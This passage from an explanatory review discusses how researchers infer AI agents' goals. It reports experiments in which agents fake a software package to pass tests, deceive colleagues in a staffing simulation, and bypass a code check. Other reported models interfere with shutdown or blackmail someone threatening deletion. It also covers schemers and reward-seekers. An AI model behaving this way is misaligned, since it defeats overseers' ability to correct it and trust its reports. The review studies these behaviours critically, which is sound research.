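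Inconsistent failures are also easier to correct. Averaging the answers from several runs reduces variance in proportion to the number of runs but leaves bias unchanged. Similarly, the bug-fixing pipeline's five retries will usually correct the coder's occasional slips, but not a package that is missing every time.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This goes further than their evidence, because bias, or consistent error, is defined only relative to a target the researchers choose. Matter's agents faked a package and passed every test in every run. If the target were passing every test, they would show no error, consistent or inconsistent, even though they consistently did something the developer didn't want. Everitt and colleagues' score has the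 same weakness, since it covers only the goal in the prompt.

Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives suited their tasks reasonably well, but they worry that where an objective is badly specified, consistent error will dominate as models improve. They had no target for some open-ended questions about safety, so they measured only how much the answers varied. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected. This is evidence that the model has no fixed answer to that question, but it doesn't show whether the model has some other goal that the question didn't reveal.

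### A preference found in private messages

People often leave an agent to work out what they want. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which four employees each have a personal agent that runs their Slack account. The agents have half an hour to staff two projects. One is a software rollout with Bob, an engineer, and the other is a review with Dan, a product manager. Each project needs one data scientist, and the two available are Alice and Carol.

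Alice and Carol only ask their agents to handle the planning. Their private messages show that both are much better prepared for the rollout but want to avoid Bob, who has harassed them. Neither knows this about the other. The system prompt forbids the agents to reveal private matters, and Dan's agent has instructions to keep asking for reasons. An agent that seeks the review must therefore mislead its colleagues, reveal private information, or refuse to explain.

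The researchers ran seven open-weight models ten times each. Of the 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol, 135 tried to get the review. A forecaster who read the messages and ascribed to each agent the goal "keep my user away from Bob" would have predicted this. A forecaster who took the request at face value would have expected the agents to fill both projects, but they did so in only 16 of the 70 runs. In most runs both agents held out for the review, and nobody joined Bob.

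Telling the agents the goal instead of leaving them to infer it made little difference. In a variation with five of the models, Alice told her agent outright to get her the review, and the numbers of agents that deceived and that disclosed changed by only a few.

The goal was much less useful for predicting how the agents would defend their choice. Of the 135 agents, 41 made a false claim, such as saying that Alice was well prepared for the review. Another 66 misled their colleagues using only true statements, and 28 did neither. Predicting each agent's behavior from these overall rates alone would score −1.50 bits per agent, barely better than the −1.58 from giving the three possibilities equal chances.

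To predict the method, it is more useful to know the prompt. Taraz and colleagues varied the instruction about confidentiality and kept everything else the same:

| Instruction about confidentiality | Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Made a false claim | Misled with true statements | Did not deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
| Moderate | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| Strict | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

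The last three columns don't add up to 100%, mainly because a few agents sought the rollout. Under the strict instruction, a forecaster could be almost certain that an agent would keep the secret. But adding "never lie" to it changed the rates of false claims and misleading statements by no more than chance would explain.

In a further experiment, Alice's agent treated the same appointment differently depending on its goal. A colleague, George, asks Alice for an hour of help at 4 pm, the only time when Bob can hold the rollout's first meeting. In the control version, Alice has no objection to Bob. Her agent asked George to move the appointment or turned down his 4 pm slot in 58 of 62 runs, and Alice joined the rollout in all 62. When Alice wanted to avoid Bob, her agent openly gave the appointment with George as a reason for refusing the rollout in 28 of 70 runs. It admitted only twice that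 the appointment could move. The difference in Alice's wishes explains both results, which a rule such as "this model treats appointments as fixed" can't do.

Even so, some models rarely used the excuse. GPT-5.6 Sol presented the appointment as a fixed obstacle in eight of ten runs, but Kimi K3 did so in only two and Qwen3.8-flash in one. A forecaster could not have predicted these figures from the main experiment, where all 20 of Kimi K3's agents deceived someone and 11 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 20 deceived nobody. The stricter confidentiality rule in the second experiment may explain part of GPT-5.6 Sol's change, but a model's record in one situation can be a poor guide to what it does in a similar one.

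Taraz and colleagues defend their use of words like "deceive" by appealing to Dennett. In an appendix, they say that someone who infers an agent's goal from the first half of a run can forecast the second half far better than someone who doesn't, and that this is usually true of their experiments. They didn't test this claim by forecasting the second half of any run, with or without a hypothesis about the agent's goal.

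Their published counts allow a rough check. Of the 135 agents that sought the review, 11 ended up on the rollout with Bob, so a forecaster who expected the rest of the run to follow from the goal would have been right about the other 124, or 92%. But someone who expected each agent to stick to its claim would have made the same prediction without ascribing a goal, just as one can predict that Dennett's lectern will stay where it is without ascribing a goal to it. A fair test would concentrate on moments when the goal calls for new behaviour, such as when somebody proposes to settle the dispute by tossing a coin, which gives each agent a 50% chance of the outcome it is trying to avoid. In the runs with strict confidentiality, the agents usually refused. Somebody did toss a coin in two runs, and in one of them the loser kept its claim anyway. This is what one would predict from the goal, but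 two tosses are far too few to measure how much knowing the goal helps prediction.

The agents may also have been acting for an imagined examiner rather than for Alice or Carol. Of the 140 agents, 41 showed signs in their reasoning of suspecting a test. Of these, 83% deceived their colleagues, compared with 74% of the rest. Most of the difference arose because the models that were suspicious more often also deceived more often, so suspicion itself doesn't seem to have had a large effect.

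### Drifting away from a goal

A correctly identified goal helps predict an agent's behavior only as long as the agent keeps that goal. Goal drift is a gradual departure from the goal an agent started with. It is easy to confuse with random errors that build up over a long run, or with a sensible response to new circumstances.

The errors of networks that imitated a step-by-step search became less consistent with each step. Hägele and colleagues explain that scatter generally accumulates unless something corrects it, and an agent acting in the real world often can't undo a step and try again. Such an agent can end up far from its goal without having acquired another one. Many runs from the same starting point would then end up scattered in all directions, whereas a change of goal would tend to shift their endpoints the same way.

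The staffing experiment shows how hard it is to recognise the second. Taraz and colleagues gave Alice weaker reasons for avoiding Bob and ran two models four times each. When the reason was harassment, Alice's agent never gave up the review. When she merely disliked Bob's laugh and humming, the agent first asked for the review in all eight runs but gave way in six. The agent may have lost sight of its goal, but an agent that always cared a little about Alice's wish and more about getting the projects staffed would also give way once Carol's agent refused to move.

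The strength of Alice's feelings doesn't fully explain the result either. In another version, she objected to Bob's accent and threatened to resign, just as she had over the harassment. Her agent still let her end up with Bob in six of eight runs, and in all eight it questioned in its reasoning whether her objection was legitimate. A forecaster who looked only at how strongly Alice felt would have expected the agent to hold out. However, Alice's friends disputed her objection to the accent, whereas they had believed her about the harassment, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent was relying on its own judgement or theirs.

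Some agents also gave away secrets they had meant to keep. They usually started by reasoning correctly about what they should not reveal. In the 38 disclosures that the researchers read closely, the agent always changed its mind because of a development in the negotiations, such as an approaching deadline, a proposed coin toss or a direct question. One agent, whose system prompt had no rule about confidentiality, decided not to mention a colleague, then reversed its decision because it thought a coin toss would do more harm. Although it drifted from its first decision, it consistently pursued the goal of keeping its user away from Bob.

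Pressure from other agents was clearly part of the cause. When the researchers stopped telling Dan's agent to demand reasons, the share of agents that revealed the wish to avoid Bob fell from 34% to 18% in the five models they compared, and false claims fell from 30% to 13%. But this compares separate runs, each lasting only about an hour of simulated time. To detect drift, an experimenter could apply such pressure in the middle of a run, remove it, and then offer the agent its original choice again. The agent should return to its earlier behaviour if it had only been responding to the pressure and its goal had not changed.

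## Experiments that test rival goals against each other

Matter could distinguish "make the tests pass" from "get the software working" because the two goals predict different behaviour when a package is missing. Other rival goals can be tested the same way, by finding a situation in which their predictions differ and seeing which prediction fails. Some of the most thorough tests of this kind involve models that interfere with their own shutdown. Two teams ran nearly the same experiment with differently worded instructions. They disagree about whether clear instructions always remove the behaviour, but agree about much of its cause.

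### Three explanations for resisting shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of easy maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would soon shut down, which would leave the task unfinished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. Palisade then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, but three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs. One, codex-mini, did so in 47% of runs even with an instruction worded to cover an unfinished task.

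At least three explanations fit these results. The model may want to survive. It may have a drive to finish its task and treat the shutdown as an obstacle. Or it may want to do what the user asks, but be unsure which of two conflicting instructions comes first. The explanations make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes the set-up:

| Change | Wish to survive | Drive to finish the task | Confusion over priority |
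|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions put shutdown first | Resistance continues | Resistance continues | Resistance stops |
| Shutdown comes after the task is done | Resistance continues | Resistance stops | Resistance stops |
| Model learns that it will never run again | Resistance increases | No change | No change |

These predictions assume that the wish or drive is stronger than the tendency to follow instructions. A model with a drive to survive but a stronger tendency to follow instructions would also stop resisting once the instructions put shutdown first.

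Palisade's own variations gave mixed evidence. When Palisade warned models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, all those tested interfered substantially more often, as expected if they wanted to survive. But Palisade thought the models had probably recognised such an unlikely story as fiction. Changing "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down" reduced interference by o3 but not by the other models.

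Asking the models for their reasons didn't settle the matter. They often said they had needed to finish the task, but some of their reports were plainly false. One model said it had followed an instruction to override the shutdown, when it had been instructed to do the opposite.

### Putting shutdown first

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind built a similar experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. Their measure of compliance was stricter than Palisade's. They counted a run as compliant only if Gemini's next action was to ask for the problem that would trigger the shutdown, so saving its answers first counted as a failure.

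Gemini complied with the shutdown in 7% of runs when there was no advance mention of it. Compliance rose to 84% when the instructions said in advance that a shutdown might come and that Gemini should allow it, and to 100% when they also said that allowing it took precedence over everything else.

Gemini also complied in every run when the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. It still complied every time when the instructions gave shutdown priority but told Gemini that a newer model would replace it and that it would not survive. With the same two sets of clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

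If a wish to survive had led Gemini to disobey its instructions in just 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no case in 1,000 runs would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance would be 37%. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a wish to survive that often overrides clear instructions in this setting. It is not evidence against a wish that Gemini sets aside whenever the instructions require it, and the DeepMind team accepts that such a mild preference may exist.

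The rise from 84% to 100% also had more than one possible cause, because the clarified instructions told Gemini to keep requesting problems as well as to put shutdown first. The team added the instruction about requesting problems because Gemini had sometimes done nothing after the warning, apparently treating this as the way to accept the shutdown, and the strict measure counted that as a failure to comply.

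Gemini's written reasoning suggests another kind of confusion. In 33% of the failures without advance warning, the reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With advance warning there were fewer failures, but 89% of them included this speculation. The DeepMind team compares the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player might reasonably assume that the puzzle is to get the key anyway. A model that reasons this way may be trying to do what the examiner wants but be mistaken about what that is.

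### When clear instructions were not enough

Palisade's researchers later tested far more models and wordings. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to complete a simple task. Some did so even when explicitly instructed not to, at rates that varied widely between models and reached a maximum of 97% (95% confidence interval 96% to 98%). When a model interferes in nearly every run despite such an instruction, it is hard to believe that it simply doesn't know what the user wants.

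The model might still be unsure whether the instruction applies when obeying it means abandoning the task. In its strongest wording, Palisade addressed this by telling the model that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Futurism, covering Palisade's tests of o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4, reported that less ambiguous instructions reduced resistance but often didn't eliminate it.

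None of the three explanations predicts how the position of the shutdown instruction affected obedience. OpenAI trains its models to rank a developer's instructions above a user's, so moving the instruction from the user's prompt to the system prompt should make its priority clearer, and a confused model should obey it more often. But Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey it there. Neither a wish to survive nor a wish to finish the task obviously explains a difference in either direction. Palisade had already seen the effect in 2025 and couldn't explain it.

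A small replication, BlueDot's one-week project *Shutdown resistance revisited*, supports both teams. It tested o4-mini 100 times with each team's style of instructions. The model interfered in about 15% of runs with Palisade's wording, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger test, and in none with wording modelled on DeepMind's. The DeepMind team also tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its experiment and found them less effective than its own, although a human reader would take the two to mean much the same thing. The statistician, who goes by past wordings, would therefore predict better here than the goal reader.

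Palisade replied that it had never attributed the behaviour to a general wish to survive, and agreed with the DeepMind team that much of it comes from something like a drive to complete the task. It disputes that clarification always removes the behaviour, because some models it tested still showed some resistance with DeepMind's key phrase. It also questions how much such a success would show, since there are so many possible prompts that a long enough search can find one that removes almost any behaviour. A long search can also largely find prompts that produce a given behaviour, so readers need to know how hard each team searched. Palisade says it found its first result on about the second thing it tried.

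Testing an explanation on many prompts makes it less dependent on a lucky one. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) presents a program that looks for unexpected behaviour, including in real conversations, and investigates each case by editing the prompt. Explanations are judged by whether they help predict the model's behaviour on related prompts, which is close to Dennett's own test.

One member of the DeepMind team distinguishes between avoiding shutdown because it would interrupt the current task and having a general tendency to preserve oneself, and sees no evidence here of the general tendency. A critic answers that nearly every goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running. A model could work this out separately for each task and behave much as if it had always wanted to survive.

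The two positions differ on remedies. If the goal comes from the prompt, a developer can add constraints to the prompt. If the model keeps finding harmful ways to serve whatever goal it has, each new constraint may block one of those ways and leave the others open. The two sides discussed an experiment that would add only a general statement that the model's real goal is to obey the user's intent. Both expected the model to keep resisting, so the experiment couldn't have decided between their positions.

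### Different goals from the same training

The AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris explain how training can leave rival goals unresolved. In their behavioural selection model, training strengthens whatever parts of a model cause the behaviour that it rewards. Very different motives can cause the same behaviour. Suppose that a coding agent earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a second model that judges its work. At least three kinds of agent would earn the maximum:

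- A reward-seeker wants the reward itself.
- A schemer wants something in the long term, such as power, and earns reward so that developers will deploy it without changing its goals.
- A kludge has a collection of narrower motives, such as passing tests and impressing the judge, which together produce the highest reward on the tasks in training.

During training, a schemer, a reward-seeker and a kludge would all exploit a faulty test if that increased their reward. After deployment, the schemer would look for ways to gain power, while the reward-seeker might go on doing whatever training would have rewarded. The kludge's behavior would depend on its mixture of motivations, and it might carry on as before. An agent that wanted only what its developers intended would get less reward than any of these whenever the reward was faulty, so training would tend to select against it.

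This argument concerns what training favours and doesn't prove what training produces. Mallen and Shlegeris expect real models to fall short of the maximum, partly because habits from earlier training persist and partly because models never try some actions that would have been rewarded. Mallen has since stressed that the account mostly leaves out an AI's reflection on its own motives, which may be a larger influence. The account also defines "motivation" so broadly that even "an opening bracket should have a closing bracket" counts. Nearly any behaviour therefore fits some motive, much as in McGregor and colleagues' theorem.

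The account suggests a way to distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer. Developers could credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, while a schemer should refuse because accepting would reveal a fault that developers would try to remove. But a model with good intentions would also refuse, so a refusal is evidence against reward-seeking but doesn't settle the more worrying question of whether the model is scheming.

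OpenAI researchers tested whether training makes models more responsive to whoever grades them. They trained models on synthetic documents that set one authority's preferences against another's, then measured whose preferences the models followed. As reinforcement learning (training by reward) continued, the models' behaviour shifted further towards the grader's preferences. When neither authority was the grader, the difference in how much the models followed each one stayed small. The models' honesty in safety tests also depended on what they thought the grader rewarded. These results favour some form of reward-seeking over an equal willingness to please anyone in charge. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current models probably seek reward for its own sake rather than as a means to something else.

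The models in the shutdown experiments might also have been trying to score well with an imagined grader. In an informal follow-up to Palisade's experiment, someone rewrote the instructions for o4-mini and codex-mini so that, after a shutdown notice, the models earned points for allowing the shutdown instead of for solving problems. Under these instructions, adding a warning that the model would never run again did not appreciably change how often the models interfered. The warning should have increased interference if the models strongly wanted to survive, but not if they wanted to score well. The experimenter chose the wording by trying several versions on the same two models, so the result needs repeating on others.

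### Do researchers see motives too readily?

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Some of the ape researchers had raised the animals themselves, and they saw sentences in the animals' signing. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded a chimpanzee called Nim, counted his signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One "sentence" of sixteen signs was a repeated request for an orange. Nobody had ruled out the simpler explanation that the animals signed almost at random until they got what they wanted.

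Summerfield and colleagues treat the intentional stance as a bias, the human tendency to see beliefs and desires in anything that acts a little like a person. They complain that research on scheming relies on anecdotes, lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and describes its results in exaggerated terms. A researcher suggested using the website TaskRabbit, and did the browsing, in the episode behind the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker there and lied to him to get past a test for robots. In another case, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and the models did so, which shows only that the models follow instructions.

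They argue that shutdown tests seem alarming mostly because of the story they tell. Suppose an experimenter asks a model to recommend one dessert and also tells it that another is better. Nobody is alarmed if the model wavers between them, yet the conflict has the same form as one between finishing a task and shutting down. A useful control would keep the conflict between a task and an interruption but make the interruption harmless to the model. If the model interfered just as much, there would be no reason to explain its behavior by a goal of survival. The dessert comparison fits occasional wavering much better than it fits a model that disobeys an explicit instruction in 97% of runs.

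A researcher who worked on several of the criticised studies accepts much of this, but thinks the need for controls depends on a study's purpose. Controls are essential for measuring how likely a model is to misbehave. They matter less when the aim is to find any exception to a developer's claim that a model always follows its rules, because one clear exception disproves the claim.

The same researcher defends the language of beliefs and desires against Summerfield and colleagues, who compare a model to an actor. An actor's willingness to betray friends on stage is little evidence of how the actor behaves elsewhere. The researcher replies that a role has its own beliefs and desires, and that users mostly meet one role, the assistant. Both points are right for forecasting, since knowing the role helps to predict what the model will do, but the forecaster also has to know whether a new prompt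 will change the role.

Another reply is that nobody can define strategic deception without ascribing beliefs, since it means trying to make someone believe what one doesn't believe oneself. Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to use such language only where an experiment supports it. They praise an Anthropic study that compared how a model behaved when it had been led to expect retraining with how it behaved when it had not.

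Later investigations of apparent misalignment have often found less sinister explanations than the first reports suggested. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten examples. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed someone who threatened to delete it. It did so in 86% of runs when the prompt told it to consider what its situation implied for its ability to continue pursuing its goals, but in only 18% without that sentence. A forecaster who ascribed a strong wish to survive to the model would have failed to predict most of this drop, although the remaining 18% still needs an explanation.

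A drive to finish a task doesn't explain some results well. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the system replacing them shared their aims. But in their reasoning, some models doubted what they had read about the replacement, while others wrote that self-preservation was critical. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that researchers cannot yet distinguish self-preservation from simpler patterns triggered by a scenario's design. It adds that the studies it reviews tested only sudden, obvious threats, not quieter behaviour such as hiding abilities or gathering resources.

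Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make similar criticisms of research on deception and flattery, including that its concepts are vague and its tests of cause are weak. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that researchers deliberately look for alarming behaviour, so it remains unclear how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

### Inferring beliefs and goals together

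An experiment can test a model's goal only if the experimenter knows roughly what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* contrasts models with animals. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, mate, and escape or fight off danger, so they can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. Researchers can't assume such basic goals for a language model. A model might interfere with a shutdown because it wants to survive and believes the threat is real, or because it wants to please an examiner and believes the threat is a puzzle.

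Changing the prompt to test a model's goal can also alter its beliefs. In one demonstration, a system prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini held to this so firmly that the researchers think the prompt had changed its belief about its identity. With less plausible prompts, such as one that cast it as a secret agent lying to the President, Gemini almost always dropped the role after a single request to stop role-playing. So when a model resists more after reading that it will never run again, it may want to survive, it may be playing a character who does, or it may have decided that the situation is a game. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, likewise found many ways an artificial test can obscure the motive.

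To tell whether a model wants to survive or is playing a part, an experimenter has to vary the stakes and the plausibility of the scenario independently. A model that wants to survive should react more strongly to a believable threat to its existence than to an unbelievable one. If it is playing a part, its reaction should depend more on how dramatic the threat is than on how believable it is.

A chatbot's only actions are its statements, so when two of them conflict, it is hard to tell which reflects a belief. An agent with tools is easier to study because researchers can also check whether its actions match what it says.

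*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an investigation of the model Kimi K2 Thinking that tested a belief and a goal separately. Kimi had to add an automatic check to a software project and save the change. The project already contained many errors, and the check blocked the change until someone fixed them. In 13% of runs, Kimi broke its instructions by getting the change through without fixing every error. It may have found the work tedious or believed that it wasn't supposed to fix the errors.

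If Kimi was avoiding work, it should have broken the rule less often when there were fewer errors, and its violation rate did fall smoothly as the number of errors fell. If it had instead misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have said that the errors didn't need fixing when the investigators asked about the same case in the third person, but it never did. The investigators concluded that the model was being lazy, in the sense that laziness predicts its behaviour across these variations.

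They then tested whether Kimi was also trying to hide what it had done. They let it choose between a broad review of its work, which would expose the workaround, and a narrow one, which wouldn't. If Kimi was trying to hide the workaround, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after breaking the rule, but it didn't. This is weaker evidence, since Kimi might have suspected a test or failed to see what the choice implied.

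A gradual change in behaviour doesn't always favour one goal over another. Suppose a model deliberately does badly on a test, but less often as the instructions to do well become clearer. It may have been confused about what the user wanted, or it may have feared that a high score would prevent its deployment and gradually given more weight to the instructions. *Why did my model do that?* first attributed such behaviour in o3 to confusion. After readers tried further variations, its investigators called that explanation consistent with their evidence but "far from conclusive".

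## Whether the goal belongs to the model or to the whole loop

A chess computer is a single machine with a single program, so its opponent doesn't need to ask which part is trying to win. A pipeline has several parts that someone could reasonably call the agent. The bug-fixing example includes a trained model whose weights don't change, a system prompt that casts the model as a coder, a separate run with its own history for each call, a program that joins the calls together, and the people who wrote the prompts and filed the bug report. If a developer replaces only one of these, the forecast "it will try to make the tests pass" may or may not still hold, depending on what "it" refers to.

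### Five candidates

A developer can move the same trained model from one pipeline to another. If the model reports when it is stuck, and does so in two very different harnesses, the habit probably comes from its weights, as does any goal that explains it. It is less clear whether a model's habits are steady enough for it to count as pursuing a goal. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for both internal representations and dispositions to act, and reach only a tentative view about the dispositions.

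The same weights can produce opposite behaviour, which makes it hard to attribute a goal to the model itself. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) traces this to the training text, whose many authors had different beliefs and desires. The model is not tied to any one of them at the start, and its context narrows down what sort of author would have written the next line. On this view, the goal belongs to a character that the model plays.

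The computer scientist Murray Shanahan adds that a model can play a distribution of characters at once. In a game of twenty questions, a model that says it has thought of an object may not have settled on one. If someone reruns its last answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Similarly, a coder that has read only the bug report may not yet have settled into a character that fakes packages or one that doesn't. The forecaster can find out how often each character appears by running the same opening many times.

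Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, argue that such characters are real patterns in Dennett's sense, because we can predict a conversation by ascribing beliefs and desires to a character, while nobody could predict it from the computation. They are answering the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks the character is an illusion. Successive replies may come from different data centres, and Birch compares this to seeing a new doctor at every appointment, with only the notes to connect them. Keeling and Street reply that copies of one model have identical dispositions, whereas two doctors don't. They also hold that the user and the model sustain the character together, like players in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. In the bug-fixing pipeline, though, the coder gets its replies from a command line and a test suite, which don't represent the character, so only the model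 and the prompts sustain it.

A third possibility is that the goal belongs to the individual run. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers sets aside whether models have real beliefs and desires and speaks of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which a system has if we can interpret its behaviour that way. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) sets out the steps of his argument about what has them. The weights are only numbers and compute nothing by themselves. A particular piece of hardware serves many users, and a conversation can move from one machine to another. Even the model can change partway through a conversation without the user feeling that someone else has taken over. That leaves the thread, a series of steps that each receive the history of the one before.

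Suppose each new coder call in the bug-fixing pipeline receives the plan and the latest test output but not the previous coder's conversation. The pipeline then contains up to seven threads, one for the planner and six for the coder's attempts. If the coder decides in its second attempt to replace a temporary fake later, that decision won't carry over to the third attempt unless the coder left a note in the files.

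Congdon doubts that even threads are unified. Many models send different tokens through different parts of the network, and Congdon expects that one could alternate between two companies' models token by token and still get a coherent reply. If so, much of what looks like a steady purpose lies in the accumulated text rather than in whichever model produces the next token.

One reason to attribute the goal to the whole pipeline is its memory. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, which combine a language model with a store of beliefs, aims and plans written as ordinary sentences. They argue that we can reason about what such a system will do from its beliefs and desires, and that it has beliefs and desires according to a wide range of theories, though perhaps not those that require an internal organisation like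 ours. If the sentence "try the backup server next" is stored only in the harness's memory, the plan belongs to the model and the memory together.

A pipeline with several agents may also reach decisions that its members reject. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss a voting problem that applies easily to software. Suppose three reviewer agents must decide whether to submit a change, and all agree that they should submit it only if the fix is genuine and the change is safe.

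| | Genuine fix? | Safe change? | Submit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the program takes a vote on each condition and submits when both pass, it will submit a change that two of the three reviewers would have held back. A forecaster who asked each reviewer whether to submit would get the pipeline's decision wrong. List and Pettit conclude that a group that keeps its judgements consistent has to be able to hold views that most of its members reject. But someone who knew the voting rule and each reviewer's answers on the two conditions could predict the decision without ascribing a goal to the group.

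A group also needs some unity to have a goal. The philosopher Nicholas Shea observes in *Representation and Agency* that accounts like Dennett's, which read goals off behaviour, already require some coherence. Someone who wants both food and their friends' respect has to balance the two fairly consistently, without pursuing one in ways that undo what they just did for the other. The bug-fixing pipeline sometimes fails this requirement. The coder's reply that it can't get the package is meant to alert someone, but the program keeps it from reaching a human until the sixth failure.

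Finally, the goal may belong to the people who set the task. The philosopher Tom Cochrane argues in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026) that a program is an agent only if its goals don't depend on a human. In his view, an AI system may invent unexpected sub-goals, but these mean nothing apart from what people asked for, just as running past a defender means nothing outside a game of football. The staffing experiment by Taraz and colleagues gives this view some support, since the agents acting for Alice and Carol nearly always pursued what the two privately wanted, and the best guide to an agent's goal was what the person it served wanted.

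### Purposes from outside

*AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (Shea, 2026) makes a related argument about where purposes come from. It accepts that AI agents have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but argues that people imposed those purposes on them, whereas living things have purposes of their own. Shea thinks even AI systems that pursue goals nobody wanted them to have lack purposes of their own. Shea doesn't think a system must be made of living tissue to have its own purposes, and sees tiny hints that AI systems could come to have them.

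Most forecasts don't depend on who imposed the goal. Dennett's chess computer never chose to play chess, but its opponent can still predict its next move by looking for the best one. Fourie (2025) also treats advanced AI systems as artefacts whose goals come from design, training and deployment, and uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity to explain what an imposed goal requires. In Aristotle's example, a saw must be made of iron to cut. Likewise, a system that pursues a goal over a long period may need resources, or need to keep running, whoever chose the goal.

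The origin of a purpose could matter once the task is over. An animal that has eaten finds something else to do. If Shea is right, a pipeline with no task left has no purpose of its own to pursue, so we should expect it to stop. In the DeepMind experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted shutdown in every run once it had submitted its answers, which fits this prediction. However, a model with purposes of its own might also have accepted shutdown if following instructions took priority over them.

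An imposed purpose may also be one that nobody intended. Nobody asked Matter's agents for a fake package, for example. The company that trained the model, the developer who wrote the system prompt and the customer who filed the bug report may also impose conflicting purposes, and we can't predict which one the coder will follow just from knowing that its purpose came from outside. Shea's distinction may matter a great deal for how we should treat AI systems, but a forecaster who relied on it to predict obedience would often be wrong.

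### Swapping the model and the harness

A developer can test which part of a pipeline a goal depends on. The developer keeps the harness, swaps in a different model and checks which of the rival goals now best predicts the pipeline's behavior. Then the developer restores the original model and changes the harness. A goal that changes with the model but not with the harness is best ascribed to the model. If it changes only with the harness, knowing which model is running does little to predict it. If the effect of changing one depends on which version of the other is in place, the goal belongs to the combination.

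Suppose two forecasters use this test on the missing package. One thinks the coder wants the tests to pass and gives a 90% chance that they will. The other thinks it wants working software and gives 10%. In Matter's experiment, the tests passed in every run without countermeasures, whether the model was Qwen or GPT-5.6 Luna, so the first forecaster is ahead by log₂(0.9/0.1), or 3.17 bits per run. Adding the countermeasures to the harness reversed this result for Qwen. The tests never passed, so the first forecaster is behind by the same amount.

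Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment gives the opposite answer, since within the same harness, how often an agent reported being stuck depended heavily on which Claude model was running. Their GPT-5 result can't be part of this comparison because GPT-5 ran in Codex, so both the model and the harness differed, a problem that affects any comparison of products from two companies.

A harness can also change what an agent does without changing its goal. An agent whose goal was to finish the job by any permitted means would fake the package until Matter's rule forbade it, and then use the new reporting tool. That single goal fits all of Qwen's runs, so the harness may have changed only what was permitted and possible. Matter could test this by adding the reporting tool without the rule. An agent with this goal might then go back to faking, whereas one that faked only because it had no way to ask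 for help should stop.

Some changes to the prompt seem to replace the goal itself. Congdon notes that telling a model to act as a villain can reverse its apparent beliefs at once, and questions how useful it is to ascribe beliefs that a single prompt can displace. Such ascriptions are of little use to someone who knows only which model is running, but they can still help someone who knows the prompt, as long as nothing in the run overrides it.

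### What would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, proposes a different test for identifying which part of a system is pursuing the goal. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A mouse that goes left to reach some cheese would go right if going right led to the cheese, whereas a falling stone would not change course whatever the effects of its fall.

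They make this precise with two layers of causes. The lower layer contains events, such as the coder's action, the test result and the submission of the change. The upper layer contains a mechanism for each event, which determines how that event depends on earlier ones. The mechanism behind an action is the system's policy. An experimenter who alters the mechanism of a later event and sees the policy change in response has found an agent.

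Suppose that a failed attempt in the bug-fixing pipeline damages the project, so that every retry makes success less likely. The controlling program will still call the coder again after each of the first five failures, so by this criterion it is not an agent. Now suppose the tests run on a fresh machine that discards any home-made package, and the prompt explains this. A coder whose goal is to pass the tests should stop writing fake packages and try something else, such as editing the tests. If it does, it counts as an agent. The pipeline that contains it also counts as one in a limited sense, because it adapts only where the model, rather than the code, chooses the next step.

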